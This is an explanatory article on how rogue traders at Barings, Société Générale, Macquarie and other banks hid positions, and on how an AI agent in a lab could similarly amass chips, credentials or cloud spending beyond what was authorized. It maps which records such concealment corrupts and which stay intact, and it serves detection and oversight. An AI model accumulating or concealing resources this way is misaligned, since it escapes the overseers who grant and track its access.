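# Detecting hidden accumulation of resources inside an organization: rogue traders and AI agents

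## How an organization keeps track of what its members hold

On January 20, 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, held EUR 49 billion in stock index futures, contracts whose value moves with a share index such as Germany's DAX. Kerviel had built up the position since January 2, though his desk was only allowed a net EUR 125 million. The bank spent three days selling in a falling market and lost EUR 6.4 billion. His earlier hidden trades had made EUR 1.5 billion, so the net loss was EUR 4.9 billion, according to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report the bank's own inspectors completed that May.

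The bank's records had not shown this position, although the contracts were in its systems. A week after the discovery, Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) explained why. The futures were genuine, and the bank had booked them as such and settled the daily cash payments on them. But Kerviel had also entered fictitious trades, records of deals that no outside party ever made, which seemed to cancel the futures. When the bank calculated its risk from both sets of trades, the result was close to zero.

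Regulators and newspapers call someone like Kerviel a rogue trader. What he did is a form of concealed accumulation, which means building up more resources than were authorized while the organization's records fail to show it. The same problem can now arise with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running code and using tools, with little human input at each step. Agents inside the laboratories that develop AI work with computing chips, passwords and sometimes money, and an agent could gather more of these than anyone meant it to have. Banks have three decades of inquiries into how people concealed what they had built up and why the staff responsible for noticing did not. How far that experience applies to agents depends first on how banks and AI laboratories record who holds what.

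### A futures trade from order to limit check

Suppose a bank's trader buys 100 futures on the DAX stock index. In late 2007 each contract represented about EUR 200,000 of shares, so the purchase creates a position of about EUR 20 million, though the trader does not pay that amount. A position is what a trader holds or owes in a market. If the index rises 1 percent, the bank gains about EUR 200,000, and if it falls 1 percent, the bank loses that much.

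The trader belongs to the front office, the staff who trade. After the deal, the trader or an assistant enters the product, quantity, price, date and counterparty (the other side of the deal) in the bank's own system. The bank bases most of its later calculations about the trade on this entry, which is often made by someone whose bonus depends on the result.

The exchange keeps its own record of the trade. A clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees payment to both, takes over the other side of the trade and reports it to the bank, usually through a broker. The person under scrutiny cannot add to or change this independent record. Banks also trade directly with one another, "over the counter". These trades have no such record, so the outside evidence is a confirmation, a message in which the other bank agrees that the deal exists.

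The clearing house also requires margin, which is cash held as security for the position, and demands more when the position loses money. Bonds can replace part of the cash, and they made up most of the opening deposit at Société Générale. If the deposit were 5 percent, the example trade would need EUR 1 million. If the DAX then closed 1 percent lower, the clearing house would issue a margin call, a demand for another EUR 200,000 in cash. If it closed higher, the bank would receive cash. These payments occur almost every day for a real position on an exchange but never for a fictitious one.

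The back office then confirms, settles and records trades. Its main tool is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same thing, kept by different parties, and explaining every difference. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's financial regulator fined the Australian bank Macquarie, describes a typical arrangement. Each day an operations team compared a system that the traders filled in with another that took its data directly from the exchanges. Any mismatch was a "break", and the team had to resolve it with the trader or escalate it. The FSA, the FCA's predecessor, used the word more widely in its *Final Notice* (2012) on the Swiss bank UBS, to mean any item that does not reconcile between two systems or two counterparties. Many breaks have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped price or a trade entered late, which is partly why people learn to let them pass without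 investigating.

The middle office measures profit and risk. At Macquarie, traders sent in an estimate of the day's profit or loss, and a team called product control checked it against the positions in the book. Banks draw the boundaries of the middle office differently. UBS put product control in its finance division, while at Société Générale a middle-office assistant entered trades on the traders' behalf.

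Risk depends on how positions combine. If the trader in the example also sells EUR 19 million of DAX futures with a later expiry date, the gross position (the total regardless of direction) is EUR 39 million, and the net position (what is left after opposite positions cancel) is EUR 1 million. Kerviel's division specialized in arbitrage, buying one portfolio and selling a nearly identical one to earn the small difference in price. According to the Société Générale note, that business needs very large gross amounts to earn anything. His managers therefore expected to see a very large gross position and a small net one.

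Many banks summarize risk further, in a single number called value-at-risk. *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, 2002), an inquiry into losses at the Irish bank's Baltimore subsidiary, Allfirst, describes the calculation. Allfirst's model generated 1,000 hypothetical sets of exchange rates and volatilities, calculated the portfolio's gain or loss under each, and took the tenth-worst result. Under the model, a worse loss should occur only about 1% of the time. Allfirst limited the value-at-risk of all its currency trading to $2.5 million and allotted $1.55 million of that to one trader, John Rusnak.

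Last, a manager compares the figures with the limits. At Société Générale, a desk manager's two main duties of this kind were to check that the desk's net position stayed under EUR 125 million, and to look regularly at the database of the day's trades and at a tool that broke down the sources of profits and losses. According to the inspectors, Kerviel's manager checked the net position properly but never looked at the database or the tool. Checking the net position could not have exposed the fraud, because a fictitious trade entered in the front-office system at the start of the chain is automatically included in the net position, the value-at-risk figure and the limit check. It can be exposed only by a comparison with something outside the chain, such as the exchange's record, the counterparty's confirmation or the movement of cash.

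The arrangement also depends on segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person or agent can carry it out, approve it and record it alone. The London merchant bank Barings did not segregate duties in Singapore, where Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the back office.

### Exceeding authority, accumulating and hiding

In January 2008, Kerviel exceeded his authority, accumulated a position and hid it, all with the same trades. Each of these can happen without the others, although accounts of rogue trading tend to treat them as a single offence.

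From November 2004, Kerviel and his manager exchanged e-mails about bets on index futures. Kerviel opened and closed these bets within the day, so no positions accumulated. The bets had nothing to do with his assignment, but the manager tolerated them. The Société Générale inspectors counted this tolerance among the reasons that Kerviel could later operate so freely.

At UBS, a London desk also exceeded its risk limits openly. It did so four times between June 23 and July 15, 2011, and people in the front office learned of it each time. On one occasion the desk's supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit and reminded them to ask permission first. On another, the trader Kweku Adoboli asked to hold a position above his limit overnight. According to the FSA, he was concealing far larger positions throughout this period, so his openness about a small excess was no evidence that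 he was disclosing the rest.

Large holdings can be open and permitted, so their size is informative only when compared with what the holder is supposed to be doing. Several operating centres in Kerviel's part of the bank ran cash balances above EUR 1.3 billion in the normal course of business. At the turn of 2008, Kerviel's own centre showed a surplus of EUR 1.3 billion. The inspectors considered this abnormal for someone trading the products Kerviel was permitted to trade, but not abnormal in itself. Barings had the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry, notes that Leeson's authorized business already involved exceptionally large positions across exchanges in two countries. Those positions were supposed to carry almost no risk, and they made the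 unauthorized ones easier to hide.

Employees can also hide things other than open positions. By December 31, 2007, Kerviel had closed all his concealed index positions, but he kept fictitious trades on the books because he had about EUR 1.5 billion of profit that he could not explain. In 1992 and 1993, managers at the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated trading from the custody of securities, but they continued to run the branch without that separation, according to the joint statement in the FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995).

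A control designed to detect one of these may miss another. A limit catches declared excess. A size threshold flags honest accumulation as readily as concealed accumulation, and it produces many false alarms if large holdings are normal. Concealed accumulation, as defined above, depends on what was authorized, what someone holds, and whether the records show it, regardless of motive. An investigator can therefore identify it in an AI agent's holdings without first settling whether a model intends anything. An agent that leaves rented machines running after a task, on an account that nobody reviews, meets the definition even if it has deceived no one.

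### Chips, credentials and money in an AI laboratory

Like a trading firm, an AI laboratory has scarce resources, people who grant them, and systems that log their use. Details vary between laboratories, but the outline below describes the usual arrangement.

Computing power is the first resource to track, because training and running models takes so much of it. Research leaders divide the available chips among teams, usually as quotas. Someone who wants to run an experiment submits a job to a scheduler, a program that queues requests and assigns chips as they come free. The scheduler logs which account submitted each job, how many chips the job got and for how long. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour, so a job that occupies 512 chips for ten hours uses 5,120 GPU-hours. If the laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, that company also meters their use and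 bills the laboratory.

Credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system, are tracked differently. A security team decides which roles may reach which systems, an identity service issues the credentials, and a protected store holds the most sensitive ones. The identity service logs what it issues, and the systems log who signs in. But credentials have no natural quantity to measure, and a copy works as well as the original. The log of issued credentials therefore shows who should have one, but other people and programs may have copies.

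The finance department sets budgets, approves purchases and pays invoices, and the company's bank statements provide an outside check. But much of the spending happens without a purchase order. Starting a machine on a cloud account, for example, commits the company to pay for it, so anyone with the right credential can spend the company's money. The same is true of other services that charge by use.

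The lowest-level record is telemetry, the measurements that machines and networks report automatically, such as chip activity, power draw and traffic. It can show that chips are busy when the scheduler lists them as idle, but not who authorized a job or why.

A laboratory's records resemble a bank's fairly closely in some ways and poorly in others. The description a user attaches to a job is like a trader's entry because the interested party writes it. A cloud company's bill is the closest equivalent to an exchange's statement. For chips the laboratory owns, there is no counterparty and no clearing house asking for cash each evening, so the laboratory has to rely on telemetry to check their use, and telemetry is independent only if agents cannot write to it. Chips, credentials and spending are also recorded in separate logs, often held by separate teams, so somebody would have to join them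 to learn what a given agent holds in total.

Agents have this access because their work needs it. An engineer might ask an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The agent has to read the code and the logs, change something, test it on a few chips, and repeat this perhaps forty times overnight. It needs one credential for the code, another for the data, and the right to submit jobs. If a person had to approve each step, the agent would save the engineer little time, so engineers tend to grant standing permissions that cover whatever the task might require.

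The agent often works under the engineer's own account, or under one that several programs share. The log then gives only the account name, and someone has to work out separately whether a person or an agent acted. The records in the Kerviel case were clearer than those an agent leaves when it uses a human's account. The first Société Générale note accused Kerviel of misusing other people's access codes, but the inspectors later found no sign that he had used anyone's identity without that person's knowledge. They could also establish that Kerviel's assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades, because those entries carried the assistant's own identifier.

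### Six cases

The evidence on banks comes mostly from six cases. Four involve traders already mentioned: Leeson at Barings, Rusnak at Allfirst, Kerviel and Adoboli. The other two involve a bond trader at Daiwa in New York and a junior metals trader at Macquarie in London, whom the FCA does not name.

Two of the durations are less certain than the rest. For Daiwa, the regulators' joint statement dates the loss-making trading from 1983 to September 1995, whereas *The Daiwa Bank Case*, a summary of the shareholders' lawsuit that followed, puts the cover-up at eleven years. The loss was about $1.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited* (1995). For UBS, the regulator examined only June 1 to September 14, 2011. In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, Keith (2012) held that Adoboli's unhedged trading was also fraudulent in an earlier period,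 when it caused no provable loss, but he gave no starting date, so the table gives a minimum duration for UBS.

| Case | Time hidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | about 2½ years | £927 million |
| Daiwa, 1995 | 11 to 12 years | about $1.1 billion |
| Allfirst, 2002 | about 5 years | $691 million |
| Société Générale, 2008 | about 2½ years | €4.9 billion |
| UBS, 2011 | at least 3½ months | $2.3 billion |
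| Macquarie, 2022 | 20 months | about $58 million |

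## How rogue traders hid their positions

A trader cannot stop an exchange or another bank from recording a real trade, so the six traders falsified their employers' records instead. Some left out real holdings, others added fake trades, and most combined several methods. The inquiries describe some of these schemes in enough detail to trace each entry.

### Barings: an account missing from London's reports

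Futures brokers keep an error account for trades they cannot immediately match to a customer, perhaps because a clerk misheard an order. Staff investigate each trade, and senior staff normally receive reports on the account. Leeson's office in Singapore opened error account 88888 in July 1992. Around July 8, he asked a systems consultant to remove it from the office's daily electronic reports to London, according to *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that draws on the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The account stayed out of those reports until Barings collapsed on February 26, 1995.

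Barings' Singapore office listed account 88888 in its books as an error account, while SIMEX, the Singapore exchange, listed it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. The Independent reported that staff and directors in Singapore also thought it was a London account. They therefore had little reason to question it, and the people in London who might have questioned it did not know it existed.

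Leeson did not remove the account from the margin file, which London received separately. Singapore's government inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that Baring Securities, the group's securities company, received details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day, according to the 1995 news article *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

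Leeson used account 88888 in three ways, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a barristers' summary of a lawsuit against the auditors. He booked unauthorized trades there, moved in positions that he had failed to match by the end of the day, and altered the prices of legitimate trades so that they looked more profitable than they were, with 88888 bearing the cost.

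Leeson changed the recorded prices of cross-trades, in which one member of an exchange acts as both buyer and seller, matching two of its own accounts at the market price. He made many of these trades between account 88888 and account 92000, which held the arbitrage business that Barings had authorized. He then told the settlements staff to split each trade into several smaller ones in the office's books and change the prices. On January 26, 1995, for example, 88888 bought 16,276 contracts on the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, from 92000. The price on the exchange was 18,210, but the average price in the books was 18,378. Each index point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the 168-point difference moved about 1.37 billion yen of profit into 92000 and added the same amount to the losses in 88888. The net transfer from five cross-trades between January 20 and 26 was about 2.2 billion yen.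 In 1994, Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million but actually lost £185 million.

Those losses left a deficit in 88888, and Leeson had to hide it whenever the office drew up its accounts. At the end of September 1992 he arranged for Baring Securities to send him a payment. It arrived on October 1, but he credited it to 88888 as if it had arrived on September 30. He did the same at the end of December. From February 1993 he used a simpler method in most months. He had false entries made on the last day of the month to cancel the balance and reversed the next day, so anyone who checked only at month-end would have seen a balance of zero. If the account was £20 million in deficit on March 30, a false credit of £20 million would bring it to zero on March 31, and the deficit would return on April 1.

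At some month-ends and year-ends, including December 1993, Leeson sold options instead. The buyer of an option pays a premium at the start for the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Leeson credited the premiums to account 88888, which reduced the deficit. The trades were real, but each one left Barings with an obligation that could cost far more than the premium. At the end of December 1994, he covered the deficit with a fictitious option trade.

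Because futures settle daily, an account can have a zero balance and still hold an enormous position. The auditors did not test account 88888 for open positions, and the High Court held that they were entitled to assume an account with a zero balance had none. The court found that their procedures would have detected any unauthorized trading except trading hidden by forcing balances to zero. But it found them negligent for accepting that the October 1 payment had arrived a day earlier.

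By the end of 1994, the hidden losses had passed £200 million. The group's draft accounts for that year nevertheless showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia.

### Société Générale: false trades, false losses and false provisions

Leeson left an account out of the reports, whereas Kerviel added false entries to the bank's systems. The Société Générale inspectors found three kinds of false entry, each suited to a different stage of a position.

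While a position was open, the fictitious trades that offset it also hid its gains and losses. Suppose he had bought EUR 200 million of DAX futures and entered a fictitious sale of the same size. If the index then rose 1 percent, the real futures would gain EUR 2 million and the fictitious sale would appear to lose EUR 2 million. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades of this kind but did not claim that the list was complete.

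This method stopped working once he closed the real position. The profit was then fixed and no longer moved with the market, so a fictitious sale left on its own would have looked like a new position. He needed an entry that produced a loss of the right size and no position at all. On March 1, 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar company, at EUR 63 each and a sale of the same number at EUR 53. Neither trade took place. The calculation is short:

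2,266,500 × (EUR 53 − EUR 63) = −EUR 22,665,000

The number of shares bought equalled the number sold, so the bank's records showed no holding in SolarWorld, only a loss of about EUR 22.7 million. That false loss cancelled the same amount of real profit. The inspectors found 115 cases of him using such pairs of trades at off-market prices.

Kerviel also used provisions, which are adjustments that trading assistants enter to correct errors in the model that values a trader's book. A typical provision was at most a few hundred thousand euros. The inspectors identified at least nine that served to hide his earnings, ranging from EUR 63 million to almost EUR 1.5 billion. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he needed to cancel them before then. Eight of the nine began and ended within one calendar month, some lasting a single day. The other ran from July 31 to August 1,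 2007, so it was in place when the month-end check was due.

He could replace one kind of entry with another when someone asked questions. At the start of 2008, eight fictitious forwards (private agreements to trade at a set price on a later date) hid his profits from 2007. On January 9, after staff queried them, he cancelled all eight. That would have exposed the profits, so he asked his assistant to enter a provision of about EUR 1.5 billion the next morning.

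### Why Kerviel hid a profit

Kerviel hid a gain of EUR 1.5 billion because anyone who saw it could have worked out that he had gone far beyond his desk's EUR 125 million limit. Even if he had used the whole limit himself, prices would have had to rise twelvefold to earn that much. He declared earnings of EUR 43 million for 2007, which had grown so fast that his managers already had reason to examine them.

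By adjusting the size of his fictitious losses, he could also let some of the hidden profit into his official results. In December 2007 he transferred EUR 1.51 billion of real earnings out of the portfolio that held the futures and entered fictitious forwards with losses of EUR 1.47 billion to offset them. The difference of EUR 39.3 million went into his official results, where it more than covered a EUR 36 million loss from day trading in shares. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken money from the bank, but higher official earnings could have brought him a larger bonus.

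### How Kerviel gained time to cancel

The other side of every fictitious trade either did not exist or had never heard of the deal. The back office would eventually try to confirm the trade with the other side or settle it, so Kerviel had to cancel each trade before then and replace it with a new one.

Trades with a deferred start date gave Kerviel time before the bank checked them with the other party. Such a trade takes effect well after the parties agree to it, and banks ordinarily confirm it only shortly before it starts. Société Générale confirmed these trades five days before the start date. If Kerviel entered a trade on June 1 with a July 1 start date, nobody would contact the other party for more than three weeks. He could cancel it in late June before the confirmation, enter another one due to start in August, and repeat this for as long as he held the real position.

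He also chose counterparties that would not raise objections. The front-office system accepted placeholders such as "pending", which staff used legitimately when a client was not yet in the database. A trade with a placeholder was included in risk calculations but did not reach the back-office systems or the accounts. For other trades, he entered the bank's wholly owned subsidiary ClickOptions as the counterparty. The bank did not confirm trades within the group, and it reconciled its positions with ClickOptions only once a month.

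The inspectors' breakdown of the 947 offsetting trades shows how heavily he relied on such counterparties. In 743 trades the counterparty field was empty or contained a placeholder, another 202 named an internal counterparty, and only two named an outside bank. The inspectors acknowledged that some of the 358 trades with an empty field may have been ordinary booking errors, but they thought there were far too many for most of them to be errors.

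Kerviel had to track when each fictitious trade would be checked, cancel it in time and enter a replacement that matched his real position that day. The inspectors thought this was probably a lot of work on top of his legitimate job. They suspected his assistant of knowingly helping him, but left that question to the courts.

### Macquarie: a clearing date that never arrived

The FCA named the Macquarie trader, Travis Klein, in a separate notice addressed to him, but not in its notice to the bank. Klein had joined as a graduate in 2017 and traded contracts on freight, iron ore, steel and coal. In June 2020, after mounting losses, his supervisors told him to reduce the risk in his freight book and take on nothing new for two weeks, which the desk called being "benched".

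Too few people were trading freight for Klein to reduce the risk within days, though he later accepted that he could have done it within weeks. Instead he entered fictitious trades that made the risk look smaller. He told the FCA he did this because he felt he could not disappoint his supervisors. He then continued in order to hide his losses, and by February 2022 he had entered 426 fictitious trades.

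At first Klein entered a trade in the bank's risk system, left it open for several days and then cancelled it. The exchange had no record of the trade, so the daily reconciliation produced a break, or mismatch, and the operations team asked him to explain it. Cancelling the trade removed the break, but also the trade's effect on his apparent risk, so he had to enter another one that would cause another break.

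His second method avoided the breaks. He gave each fictitious trade a clearing date at least one day in the future, which kept it out of that evening's reconciliation. Before the date arrived, he postponed it. The risk system let traders change their own entries directly, so he could keep a trade in place by editing one field. He used this method for 420 of the trades and the earlier one for 22, with 16 trades counted under both.

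Klein learned the technique from the operations team, whose check it defeated. In a chat on June 16, 2020, a member of the team suggested that Klein use future clearing dates for trades he knew would reach the exchange later, to prevent unnecessary breaks. The advice was sensible for genuine trades. The FCA dates his change of method to June 16 in one passage and to late July in another. The later date fits better with its account that his first method lasted from the middle of June to the end of July.

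Klein's constant changes to trades left a record. Macquarie counted every cancelled, amended or backdated trade, and Klein was responsible for 9,269 of the 13,311 such changes on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021, or 70 percent. Some of these came from legitimate trading, so the count does not measure the fraud directly. Klein also booked fictitious trades that offset one another, to keep differences in his daily profit below the level that would prompt questions from a second team, and he falsified broker quotes to support his valuations.

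### Allfirst, UBS and Daiwa

At Allfirst, Rusnak hid losses by recording fake options that looked like assets. According to the inquiry that the bank's parent commissioned, he entered two bogus options at the same time, one sold and one bought, with the same premium. The premiums cancelled out, so the bank had no cash to pay or collect, and he persuaded the back office that it did not need to confirm such pairs. The sold option expired the same day, while the bought one ran for some weeks. If each premium was $10 million, the next morning the bank's books would show an option seemingly worth $10 million and no matching obligation, which could hide a real loss of that size. The terms should have looked odd, because the one-day option was worth a great deal to its supposed owner, who still let it lapse. Before the remaining option expired, Rusnak could enter a new pair.

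Adoboli's scheme at UBS resembled Kerviel's. He took large real positions in index futures and entered fictitious trades that appeared to hedge them against losses. Some of these fictitious trades had delayed settlement dates, which postponed when the bank would expect an outside party to deliver or pay. The FSA found that he also booked fictitious trades to internal accounts and entered some real trades late. Like Kerviel, he kept a reserve of undeclared profits, which he called his "umbrella" and drew on to improve his results at other times.

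At Daiwa, the trader Toshihide Iguchi also controlled the records of securities that the New York branch held in custody. He sold securities from custody to cover his losses and did not record the sales, so the branch's books still listed bonds it no longer held. The trader at Barings also hid his position by omission, but he left existing holdings out of London's reports.

### Five operations and the records they leave intact

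These schemes used different products and took place over three decades, but they relied on a few methods. A trader can keep a holding off the books, offset it on paper, postpone a check, misstate a value or explain away what a check finds. Each method corrupts a particular record and leaves others intact, so someone could look for the hidden position in the intact records.

Keeping a position off the books makes the organization's list of holdings wrong, or the report of that list to supervisors, but the outside party's record and the cash movements remain correct. Leeson's account was missing from the daily reports, but SIMEX listed it, Barings paid margin on it, and the margin file contained its number. Iguchi falsified custody records, but the bonds he had sold were still missing. An agent in an AI laboratory could rent machines through an account that is missing from the laboratory's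 inventory, but the cloud company would still bill for them. To find an omission like this, someone has to start from the outside record and look for the matching internal entry, because the internal entries alone give no sign that anything is missing.

Recording fictitious trades that offset real ones falsifies the net position and the apparent profit. The real trades stay in the records at their correct sizes, and the fictitious ones increase the gross total. The exchange's statement lists only the real trades. The method works only where an organization monitors totals in which opposite entries cancel. Computing power is harder to hide this way, because simultaneous jobs add to the number of chips in use, and recording a second job cannot offset the first. A budget that subtracts refunds from spending would be more vulnerable.

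A trader can postpone a check by falsifying an entry's date or status, which takes the entry off the list of those due for review, but the history of changes usually survives. Klein's amendments accumulated in a log, and the Société Générale inspectors found most of Kerviel's fictitious trades by searching the trades he had cancelled. They also recalculated the risk for past dates from the trades still in the system months later. On those dates, fictitious trades had offset the real ones and made the risk look small. Once the fictitious trades were gone, the portfolios with hidden positions stood out. Both searches depended on systems that kept old versions of entries. A system that overwrites an entry at each edit would lose this evidence, including evidence that an AI agent kept extending the expiry date on a temporary machine.

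False prices, balances and provisions distort recorded values but generally not quantities. Leeson's altered cross-trades still added up to the number of contracts he had traded on the exchange, and SIMEX had the true price of each one. The SolarWorld pair was detectably false because a share cannot have a market price of both EUR 63 and EUR 53 at the same moment. Anyone who compared either figure with that day's published prices would have noticed. A zero balance at Barings lasted only until the next day's reversal, so the entries on either side of the month-end revealed what the balance hid. Misvaluation is a smaller problem for chips than for options, because counting GPU-hours doesn't require a valuation model, but a job's stated purpose is easier to falsify.

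Rogue traders used explanations to deal with anomalies that a check had found. These misled the checker and often left the query wrongly marked as resolved, but the original anomaly remained, and someone could still ask the supposed outside party about it. On November 23, 2021, Klein cancelled a number of fictitious trades and entered 23 new ones, which produced backdated changes of more than $50 million. Before the team that checked profits contacted him, he contacted the team and privately told one of its members that he had "screwed up the close out date". The team accepted this. Six months earlier, a supervisor had asked him why he had closed a trade after 12 days, reopened it the next day and then moved it to a future date. He answered that he had cleared it from the reconciliation report, which described what he had done but gave no reason for it.

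Kerviel's answers were often hard to follow. When a colleague asked about the eight forwards in January 2008, he replied that they reflected options transferred late and added, "I owe money to the counterparty. It will be rebooked asap". She later admitted that she had not understood. He also varied the kinds of fictitious trade so that he seldom dealt with the same staff twice. As a result, few people heard enough of his explanations to compare them.

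When their explanations weren't enough, the traders forged documents. Kerviel faked seven e-mails from outside firms. The bank's e-mail archive contained no messages from the supposed senders on those dates, and four of the forgeries had visible anomalies, such as a signature that differed from the sender's usual one. In early 1995, auditors asked Leeson about 7.8 billion yen missing from the Singapore office's balance sheet. He gave them a fax in which the head of an American broker appeared to promise payment. The fax had the header of Leeson's home fax machine, "Nick and Lisa", across the top.

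## Why hidden positions grow, and the cash they need

The losses in account 88888 stood at just over £20 million at the end of 1993 and at more than £200 million a year later. When Barings collapsed two months after that, they had reached £827 million, according to a statement by Britain's finance minister in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. The hidden loss doubled roughly every three and a half months during 1994 and about once a month in early 1995.

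Kerviel's positions grew almost as fast. Société Générale's inspectors put his concealed bet against the DAX at about EUR 850 million on January 24, 2007, EUR 2.6 billion at the end of February, EUR 5.6 billion at the end of March and more than EUR 30 billion on July 19. It doubled about every five weeks on average.

### Why a hidden loss leads to larger bets

A concealed loss stays in the hidden account until the trader confesses, somebody finds it, or a gain of the same size cancels it. The larger the loss, the larger the bet he needs to cancel it quickly. Suppose the hidden loss is £20 million. With £100 million of index futures, the trader needs the index to rise 20 percent, which could take years. With £1 billion, a rise of 2 percent is enough, and that can happen in a day. But a fall of 2 percent would double the loss to £40 million.

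Concealment also removes the usual restraints on size, because a desk limit applies only to the position that the records show. A fictitious trade of EUR 2 billion is as easy to enter as one of EUR 20 million. The trader would probably lose his job over either amount, so he has little to lose by going further, while the bank bears the extra risk. People also take greater risks to escape a loss than to secure a gain, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued.

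Early success can make the habit worse. Leeson wrote in his memoir that in July 1993 a rising market turned a £6 million hidden loss back into a profit. He was relieved, and the following Monday he used account 88888 again. He recovered every loss until that October.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Brown and Steenbeek (2001) argue in *Doubling* that Leeson followed a casino betting strategy. A gambler starts with a fixed bet and doubles the stake after each loss, so that the first win recovers all the losses and leaves a small profit.

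If the first stake is b, the stakes are b, 2b, 4b and so on. After n losses in a row, the gambler has lost:

b + 2b + 4b + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹b = b(2ⁿ − 1)

The next stake is 2ⁿb. If it wins, it covers the losses and leaves a profit of b, however long the losing run was.

Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of £1 million, doubles it after each loss, and can lose £827 million in total, the size of the hidden loss when Barings collapsed. Nine straight losses cost £511 million. The tenth stake would be £512 million, but only £316 million is left, so the gambler has to stop without recovering the losses. At even odds, the chance of nine straight losses is 1 in 512.

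That is the risk in one cycle, meaning one run of bets that ends in either a win or ruin. Over 250 cycles, roughly one for each trading day in a year, the chance of at least one ruinous run is:

1 − (511/512)²⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

The other 61 percent of gamblers finish the year £250 million ahead without a losing cycle. Their results look excellent, but they have no skill. The bets are fair, and the average gain in each cycle is zero, because a 511 in 512 chance of winning £1 million balances a 1 in 512 chance of losing £511 million. Brown and Steenbeek consider the main danger of doubling to be that high, steady returns precede the disaster and a firm may mistake them for skill. A risk measure calculated from past results would also understate the danger.

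A futures trader can get a similar effect without placing separate bets, by buying more as the price falls. Suppose he buys 1,000 Nikkei contracts at 19,000 and the index drops to 18,500. At 500 yen per point per contract, he has lost 250 million yen. If he then buys another 1,000, his average purchase price is 18,750, so the index has to rise only 250 points, instead of 500, for him to break even. But each further fall of 100 points now costs him 100 million yen instead of 50 million.

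### How well the evidence fits Leeson

Leeson described this approach in his memoir, writing that he was increasingly sure that "doubling up and doubling up would pay off". A memoir written after a conviction is weak evidence on its own, so Brown and Steenbeek looked for the same pattern in market data. They had daily prices and volumes for the products Leeson traded in Singapore from 1992 to 1995, and records of individual trades for part of that time. The exchange data did not identify who traded, so they had to look for Leeson's habits in the volume of the whole market.

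Leeson lost money when the Nikkei fell or when Japanese government bond futures rose. If he was doubling, heavy trading should have followed his bad days, and his good days should have had no such effect. The researchers tested this with a regression:

volumeₜ = α + β(Nikkei returnₜ₋₁ − bond returnₜ₋₁) + εₜ

Volumeₜ is the number of contracts traded on SIMEX on day t, the returns are those of the day before, and ε is the part of the volume that the equation doesn't explain. A doubler would produce a negative β on days after a loss. The researchers estimated β separately for days after a gain and days after a loss, in three periods of about 75 trading days each.

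From November 1994 to the collapse, β after bad days was about −441,000, so each extra percentage point of loss went with about 4,400 more Nikkei contracts the next day, on top of a base of roughly 25,800. Chance alone would produce a relationship this strong only about 1 percent of the time. The estimate for July to October 1994 was not statistically significant. The estimate for the months after Leeson left was smaller but significant, and the researchers thought it probably came from the sale of his positions in a falling market.

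The details weaken this result. In the earlier period, β after bad days was about −399,000, nearly the same size, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the period when Leeson traded most heavily, volume also rose after large favourable moves, by about three quarters as much, although that estimate was not significant either. The Kobe earthquake struck in the middle of this period, on January 17, 1995. If many people in a market trade more after any big move, that would produce a similar pattern.

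The same test on bond futures found no sign of doubling. This is a problem for the theory, because by November 1994 account 88888 made up 24 percent of SIMEX's volume in those futures, enough for one trader's habits to be visible. The researchers attribute the result to other forces that drove trading in that market.

Their more direct test used Leeson's actual positions from January 25 to February 24, 1995, which the Singapore inspectors had published. It compared his net position each day with his accumulated gain or loss. His position grew as his losses grew, and the relationship was significant at the 1 percent level. He sold only modest amounts, at times when he was ahead. But the data cover one month out of two and a half years, and part of the relationship is automatic, since a larger position in a falling market loses more money.

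The position data and the memoir make a good case that Leeson bought more as he lost more in his final weeks. They do not show that he doubled by a fixed rule, or that he traded this way from the start. His results in those weeks were uneven. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, in early February he had recovered all his losses since the start of the year. Then every market he was betting on turned against him. A quarter of the group's eventual gross losses came on a single day.

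Kerviel fits the theory less well, because he had no earlier loss to recover. He began 2008 with no open index positions and EUR 1.5 billion of hidden profit, yet within two and a half weeks he had built the largest position of all. A hidden position can therefore also grow when the trader is not chasing losses.

### How detection speed limits size

Whatever drives the growth, the size of a hidden holding when someone finds it depends on a race between growth and detection. A simple model shows how the race works. Suppose a holding starts at size X and grows at a steady rate g, so that its size at time t is Xeᵍᵗ. Suppose also that the organization finds it at a constant rate h, meaning that the chance of discovery is the same in every short interval, however long the holding has existed. The average time to discovery is then 1/h, and the probability density of discovery at time t is he⁻ʰᵗ.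 The expected size at discovery is the size at each moment, weighted by the chance of discovery at that moment:

∫₀^∞ Xeᵍᵗ · he⁻ʰᵗ dt = Xh ∫₀^∞ e^(−(h − g)t) dt = X·h/(h − g)

The last step works only if h is greater than g. Otherwise, the integral grows without limit and the expected size is infinite.

For a holding that doubles every month, g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693 per month. The table uses this rate.

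| Average time to detection | h per month | Expected size when found | Chance of exceeding 100 times the starting size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.35 | 1.2X | less than 1 in a trillion |
| One month | 1 | 3.3X | about 1 in 770 |
| Two months | 0.5 | no bound | about 1 in 28 |

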